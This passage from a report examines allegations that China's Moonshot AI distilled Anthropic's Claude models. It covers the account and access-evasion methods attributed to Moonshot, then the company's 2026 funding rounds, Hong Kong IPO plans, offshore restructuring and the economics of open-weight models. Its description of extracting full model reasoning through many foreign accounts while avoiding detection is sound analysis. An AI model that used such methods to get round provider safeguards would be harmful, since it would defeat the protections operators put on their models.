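| 8 September | Three US security agencies | Was one of six Chinese companies distilling American models on an "industrial scale" |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Used 5,380 accounts for more than 23 million exchanges, mainly with Claude Opus |

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distillation and changed its means of access to avoid detection. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that output from Fable 5 had gone into K3. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that the agencies' advisory followed in September.

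Two days after the advisory, Anthropic made its most detailed claims. It said Moonshot had passed its own users' requests to Claude through accounts in other countries, then trained on the responses. By Anthropic's figures, more than 5,000 accounts averaged about 4,300 exchanges each. One programmer with a busy agent could reach that number, but it would be strange for so many unconnected customers to average it.

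Anthropic also accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. The full reasoning is more valuable for training than a final answer because a model that learns by imitation can learn more from the steps, much as a student learns more from a worked calculation than from its result.

Anthropic is well placed to count activity on its own servers. It is less well placed to know who was behind an account, and it cannot see what Moonshot did with the answers. It also competes with Moonshot for customers. The September figures are therefore fairly good evidence of unusual use of Claude, weaker evidence that Moonshot was responsible, and still weaker evidence of what Moonshot's models learned.

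If the allegation about routing is true, some people who thought they were using Kimi received answers written by Claude. Tests run through Moonshot's service would also be less reliable. K3's open weights allow a partial check, because testers who run the model outside that service can be sure which model is answering.

### Replies from Beijing, questions in Washington

Moonshot did not respond when The Next Web asked about Kratsios's allegations. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Kratsios accepted that companies can use it legitimately. The disagreement is over access, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

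In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened an investigation into Anthropic's claims about Moonshot and similar claims about DeepSeek. Observers saw it as a gesture of cooperation before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month. The investigation does not mean that Beijing accepted Anthropic's version of events, because Beijing could investigate how a company used foreign accounts and still defend distillation.

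From April, the House Committee on Homeland Security also questioned two American customers, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, about their use of Kimi models for engineering work. DoorDash's technology chief said that giving Kimi "lower-level work" had led to "better quality, cheaper cost", Fortune reports. US officials were discussing how to make Chinese open models less attractive, perhaps by encouraging American alternatives.

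These questions could hurt Moonshot even without a ban. A large company may decide that a cheaper model is not worth the risk of receiving a letter from Congress. The option to run Kimi on their own servers will not fully reassure such customers, and those who do so may pay Moonshot little or nothing.

### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic's 23 million exchanges amount to little text by the standards of pre-training. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens per answer, they would total 46 billion tokens. K3 probably trained on at least 19 trillion, about 400 times as many. Claude's answers cannot be the source of most of K3's knowledge of the world, and they do not explain the efficiency of its design.

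They could have mattered much more in post-training, which needs relatively few but very good examples, such as examples of programming and tool use. Moonshot had to generate its own for K2, and a stronger model's solutions would save much of that effort.

They would also be cheap. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 46 billion tokens cost less than $1 million. Input tokens would raise the bill, perhaps several times over for long programming sessions, but the total would still be a small fraction of a $500 million funding round. Moonshot may therefore have needed little money for one of the more useful ingredients in its models.

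Chow reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 to make use of Fable. Fable 5 would have come too late to influence most of K3's pre-training, but a developer can add new examples during post-training within weeks. Anthropic's September figures mainly concern Opus, an older and weaker line of models, so they do little to support the part of Kratsios's accusation that named Fable.

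K3's quality does not rule out distillation, though it is sometimes offered as a defence. One Chinese blogger, quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, wrote that "this level of quality can't be achieved through distillation". K3 did score slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index, which would be hard for a model trained only to imitate Opus. But a developer can start with imitation and then train the model on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests. Moonshot did a great deal of that second kind of training, so K3 could have been trained on Opus's outputs and still outscored it.

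People close to the matter disagree about how important distillation is. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. The official has a policy to defend, and people close to the developers have reason to play down distillation.

Zhipu delayed GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One person familiar with the delay told Reuters that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, at least one leading Chinese developer relied on the output of American models enough that losing access to it helped delay a release. In the same report, Reuters identified the loss of foreign computing power as the threat to Moonshot's schedule,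 which suggests a different weakness, though Moonshot could easily have both.

Only Moonshot could properly measure how much distillation helped, by retraining a model without the disputed examples. On the available evidence, Moonshot's engineers and computing power account for K3's base model, but distillation may have made a real contribution to the skills added afterwards. This uncertainty matters more for K3.1 Pro, whose higher standing came entirely from further post-training. If that training used Claude's answers, better safeguards at Anthropic could leave Moonshot further behind, even with all the money and chips it wanted.

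## From $35 billion to an IPO filing, July to December 2026

Share prices fell across the technology industry on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) lists the main falls. The American figures are from early afternoon in New York, before the market closed.

| Company or index | Fall | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
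| Zhipu (Z.ai) | almost 30% | Sells open models that compete with Kimi |
| SoftBank | 9% | Japanese investor that traders often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI |
| TSMC | 7% | Chip shares were already falling |
| Meta | more than 2.4% | None given |
| Nvidia | 1.2% | Chip shares were already falling |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1% | None given |

### How much of the fall was due to K3?

The drop in chip shares is the hardest to blame on K3. It began before the release, and TSMC's shares fell even though the company had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. K3 was also a poor reason to expect weaker demand for chips, since it was the largest open model yet and Moonshot ran short of computing power within days. Gordon suggests that K3 shook investors' assumption that American companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones. That is a stronger reason to sell shares in American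 AI developers or SoftBank than in TSMC.

Zhipu's fall is easier to explain. K3 was clearly better than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier, and Gordon mentions no other cause. Few Zhipu shares were available to trade, so a small number of sellers could also move the price sharply.

Until June, Moonshot's valuation had stayed at a little over a third of Zhipu's, but the gap narrowed with K3. By early September, Zhipu's market value had fallen to $66 billion from at least $80 billion in June, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot was by then raising money at a $50 billion valuation, 76% of Zhipu's.

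### $3.5 billion at June's price

Moonshot set out in June to raise $1 billion to $2 billion. When the round closed in late July, it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. Some reports give the valuation as $31.5 billion, which excludes the new money.

Investors had been discussing valuations of $30 billion to $31.5 billion since June, so K3 increased the size of the round but hardly changed its price. K2 Thinking seems to have had similarly little effect on the price of the Series C, which Moonshot apparently agreed before the model came out. But the company sold fewer shares than investors wanted in December, whereas in July it sold far more than it had planned, even though it was about to ask for a much higher price.

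*Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported on 22 July, before the round had closed, that the next round could start in August at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Bloomberg's report on the July deal gives the $50 billion as a pre-money figure. At that price a share would cost 43% more than in July, so if Moonshot had waited a few weeks, it could have raised the last $1.5 billion by selling 30% fewer shares. But taking the money on offer was a reasonable precaution, because Zhipu had just lost almost a third of its value in a day.

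### The round at $50 billion

The new round took longer than its organisers had told investors it would. The Standard's *Moonshot AI opens pre IPO funding round for US50b valuation* gives a payment deadline of 15 August. KrASIA, citing the Chinese site IPO Zaozhidao, gives a final closing date of 27 August, but China Money Network still described the round as under way on 3 September.

The financing had closed by 6 October. Bloomberg's sources put the valuation at about $50 billion, in a story carried by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan as *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026). Neither the story nor the later coverage names the investors or the sum they paid. TechNode had noted in August that Moonshot had not confirmed the financing or disclosed its size.

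It is impossible to calculate how much of the company Moonshot sold without knowing how much it raised. It is also unclear whether the final $50 billion valuation was still pre-money. If Moonshot raised $3 billion and the $50 billion included that money, the share price rose 34% from July instead of 43%.

### What the Series C investors hold

IDG Capital paid $150 million for about 3.5% of Moonshot in December 2025. Moonshot sold about 10% of the company in each of its May and July rounds, which would leave IDG with about 2.8% (3.5% × 0.9 × 0.9). At a $35 billion valuation, that stake would be worth almost $1 billion.

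This figure is too high because Moonshot also sold shares at other times. It sold about 7% in the February deal and may have made another sale early in the year. EqualOcean's Leci Zhang puts the company's fundraising in the six months to May at more than $3.9 billion, $700 million more than the total of the known deals. LatePost's total for January and February exceeded the known deals by the same amount.

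| Share sales counted | IDG's stake in July | Value at $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| May and July | 2.8% | $990 million |
| February, May and July | 2.6% | $920 million |
| The same, plus another $700 million at February's price | 2.5% | $860 million |

All three rows assume that IDG bought nothing after December. New shares for staff would reduce its stake further.

By the middle estimate, IDG's shares were worth 6.1 times what it had paid seven months earlier, and all the shares sold in the $500 million Series C were worth about $3.1 billion. The headline valuation had risen 8.1-fold over the same period, partly because later investors had added cash. A pre-money valuation of $50 billion would raise the value of IDG's shares to about $1.3 billion.

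IDG has this money only on paper, at a price set by newer investors who may have better terms. Moonshot has also warned against unapproved sales of existing shares, so holders cannot simply sell to the highest bidder. Even after an IPO, early investors usually must wait months to sell.

Investors could have made a similar gain in the stock market with fewer restrictions. Zhipu went public eight days after the Series C announcement, at about a tenth of its September market value. By September, someone who bought at the offer price had made more than nine times their money, after allowing for the shares Zhipu issued in July. IDG had made about 8.8 times its money at a $50 billion valuation for Moonshot. The Series C was an excellent investment, but it seems investors could have made most of that gain by owning almost any leading Chinese AI developer in 2026.

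### From "no hurry" to a filing

In December Yang had argued against listing because private investors would supply more money. Eight months later his company had filed for an IPO.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | Moonshot reportedly considers a Hong Kong listing |
| May | It tells shareholders that it will dismantle its offshore structure |
| July | It asks shareholders to approve a listing |
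| 2 September | LatePost reports a confidential filing in Hong Kong |
| 10 September | Reports of a second listing in Shanghai |
| 6 October | Bloomberg reports a target of the first quarter of 2027 |

Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Moonshot sent investors a shareholder resolution in July, which meant a listing could follow within six months. Moonshot had decided on the IPO and begun preparing for it before K3 came out, though K3 made it easier to sell. Bloomberg's sources said the company thought the time was right because its annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million in June.

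In August the financial news service IFR reported that Moonshot might file for an IPO that month and raise about $3 billion. Moonshot called the report inaccurate, according to KrASIA, and a source told the Chinese outlet 21 Finance that the talk of an August filing was untrue. LatePost's story on the filing appeared on September 2, so either Moonshot filed in the first two days of the month or the denials were wrong.

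The planned size of the IPO also changed quickly. China Money Network reported $3 billion on 3 September, and Bloomberg reported up to $5 billion a day later. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, warns against treating the higher number as settled, though Bloomberg repeated it in October. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, $5 billion would buy 9% of the company. That is about eight times what either Zhipu or MiniMax raised in its IPO.

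Between December and July, Moonshot raised at least $6.7 billion privately, more than even the larger IPO target, which was consistent with Yang's argument. A shortage of private money was therefore probably not the reason for listing.

Unlike another private round, an IPO would let employees and early investors sell their shares, and Moonshot could later return to the market for more money, as Zhipu had. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the Shanghai plan to Moonshot's need for cash and a long queue to list in Hong Kong.

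Moonshot also had a reason to hurry, because if it listed before DeepSeek, the two would not have to compete for the same buyers. DeepSeek was planning its own IPO for 2027 and, by October, was raising 80 billion to 100 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion to $15 billion) privately, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Tencent, one of Moonshot's main shareholders, was leading that round with the battery maker CATL.

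### American banks and export controls

Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and China International Capital Corporation are sponsoring the IPO, and Bank of America joined them as a coordinator. Constantin argues that this exposes a gap in American policy. Washington restricted access to chips in order to slow companies like Moonshot, but left them free to raise money, and Western banks are now helping them do it.

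The gap exists, but closing it might have achieved less than she implies. Most of Moonshot's known investors are Chinese, including Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the state-owned China Mobile. By July, the company also needed chips more than money.

### The Cayman company

Since 2023, investors had bought shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands. It controlled, through Hong Kong, the Chinese company that employs Moonshot's engineers. Bankers call this a "red-chip" structure. The foreign parent either owns the Chinese company outright or controls it through contracts, in which case the arrangement is known as a variable interest entity, or VIE. Reports on Moonshot use both "red-chip" and "VIE".

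Chinese start-ups adopted such structures so that foreign funds could invest in dollars under familiar laws and the parent could later list abroad. Regulators have become less willing to accept these structures. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) says officials want stronger oversight and simpler compliance. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), says officials would want to know who really controls the company, which entity owns its main assets, and what a foreign shareholder's stake entitles it to in China. These questions matter more for a company with valuable models and large amounts of user data.

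Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026) reports that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, Moonshot was still undecided in April about giving up its offshore structure. It apparently considered asking for an exemption, but the prospects were poor. Global Sources' *Moonshot AI Plans to Unwind Offshore Structure Ahead of IPO* notes that only two of the 41 companies that had newly listed in Hong Kong by early April used a VIE. In May, Moonshot emailed its shareholders to say it would begin unwinding the structure.

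The Wall Street Journal described the procedure on 13 November, and ifeng summarises it:

1. Moonshot buys back early investors' shares in the Cayman company.
2. Those investors put the money into the main operating company in China.
3. The Cayman company ceases to operate.

Moonshot could hardly have bought back all its early investors' shares at the current price at once. If Alibaba has bought no more shares since its first investment, dilution would have reduced its stake to about 22% by July, worth $7.6 billion at that round's valuation. Moonshot had raised only about $8 billion in total, some of it in cloud credits. It may have paid a much lower price, or bought the shares in stages, reusing the same money.

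A lower price could also reduce the tax. If Moonshot paid IDG its original $150 million, IDG would have no profit to declare. At July's price, IDG would have a gain of about $770 million without having really sold anything. The tax treatment in either case depends on each country's rules, and Moonshot has not published the terms.

In May, The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* pointed out another worry for foreign funds, that Moonshot might have to convert their dollar investments into yuan ones, which could change their rights. The November report partly addresses this worry, since investors may still be able to deal in dollars through an entity outside mainland China.

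Moonshot had planned to finish by the end of July, according to Dina, but it was still closing down the Cayman company in November. The July deadline may have covered only the first stage, which was to make the Chinese company the one that would list. That would explain how Moonshot could file in Hong Kong before completing the rest of the work.

### What could still delay the listing

In *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, Kitson (2026) reports that Chinese data-security investigations into Moonshot and DeepSeek could change the timetable. These are probably the inquiries that China's internet regulator opened in September after Anthropic's accusations. Sacra also cites an October report in The Information alleging that outputs from OpenAI's Astra model helped Moonshot develop K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly responded.

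The Recurrent AI arbitration is also unresolved. One person told Reuters that the case was unlikely to stop the IPO but could complicate it by raising questions about ownership and disclosure (*Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder*, 2026). Recurrent and its investors were considering a second case, in the Cayman Islands, against Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong. The restructuring makes a settlement more urgent because buyers of the new shares will want to know who owns the existing shares.

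The November chip rule came after all these plans. Moonshot would have to explain in a prospectus what happens to K4 if it loses its overseas data centres. By early December 2026 the company had neither listed nor published a prospectus, and the first quarter of 2027 was still the latest reported target.

### Can an open model earn back its cost?

Buyers of the shares will want to know whether Moonshot can make money from a model that anyone can download. Dina calls open-weight AI "a hard way to make money". Moonshot has not published a profit or loss, so outsiders rely on revenue figures from people close to the company and estimates of its costs.

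Moonshot's annual recurring revenue more than tripled after the K3 launch, from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August, and the company told investors it expected $2 billion by the end of the year. One person told Bloomberg in July that daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch. Six times June's figure would be $1.8 billion a year, so either demand had partly faded by August or the shortage of computing power kept Moonshot from meeting it. Al Bayan still gave $1 billion as the current figure in October, but that number could be old, or growth may have stalled.

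Even so, the valuation looks less extravagant relative to revenue. Moonshot was worth about 100 times its ARR in the spring and 50 times at $50 billion. Sales grew faster than the valuation this time, unlike in February.

The sceptics' main objection is that if Moonshot charges enough to recover its research costs, a host with the same chips can offer the same open model for less. The host has to cover only "GPUs and energy", as Ameya Karnitkar of the software firm Larridin told Gordon, while Anthropic's prices must also cover its research.

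K3's licence is meant to prevent this. According to Sacra, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Smaller platforms have signed revenue-sharing deals. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, a negotiating position rather than a rate set in the licence. China Money Network reported in September that those talks were continuing, and Sacra had found no signed agreement with any of the three.

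Much use of K3 is free under the licence. A bank that runs K3 on its own servers for its staff does not need an agreement, and neither does a company that builds K3 into a particular feature of a product. The second exemption may cover AI code editors such as Cursor, one of Kimi's best-known users.

A deal with the American cloud companies would still suit Moonshot unusually well. Suppose a million output tokens sell for $15 and cost $9 in computing (the cost is invented). Moonshot makes $6 by selling them itself. If Microsoft sells them and hands over 30% of the price, Moonshot makes $4.50 without needing any chips. For a company that had to turn customers away, that could be worth giving up a quarter of the profit on each sale. The November rule would probably not interfere, because the American companies would be serving their own customers.

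The talks might fail. In the same example, Microsoft would keep only $1.50 of the $15, and it has other models to sell. Some of its customers might also hesitate to use a model from a company that the White House has accused of theft.

The other objection is price competition. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 in July, against $15 for K3. Moonshot could charge more because K3 was better, but Sacra notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu soon overtook it on benchmarks. Moonshot regained the lead among open models in October with K3.1 Pro, at a price a third lower. API customers can switch models in an afternoon, so the company may have to spend money to regain its lead every few months.

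Subscriptions have a different weakness, which is that heavy users can get more computing than their fee would buy through the API. Moonshot's international plans cost $19 to $199 a month. A typical programming session with K3 uses about $6 of computing at API prices, so a $19 subscriber would use $19 worth in just over three sessions. Moonshot's own cost per session is lower than its API price, and it limits each subscriber's use, but stricter limits give heavy users a reason to leave.

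Supporters of open weights can argue that releasing models this way saves Moonshot money. The company spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, and its chatbot then lost users. Since K3's release, more than 70% of new users have come from outside China, where the free download and the attention it attracts have largely taken the place of advertising. Outside programmers also adapt each model to new hardware at no cost to Moonshot.

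By the StepFun chairman's estimate, base models would cost Moonshot about $425 million to $700 million a year. To cover that from $1 billion in annual revenue, it would have to keep 43% to 70% after paying to serve its customers. With $2 billion, it would need to keep 21% to 35%, which is much more plausible. But Moonshot would also have to pay for salaries and marketing, and it wants K4 to be significantly larger than K3.

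Those percentages depend on the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) lists gross margin among the figures stock market investors will examine, along with customer retention and infrastructure spending. Moonshot has given investors several ARR figures since the spring, but the press has not reported its gross margin. If the margin were 60%, $2 billion in revenue would more than pay for the next model, but at 10% Moonshot would need to keep selling shares to build it.
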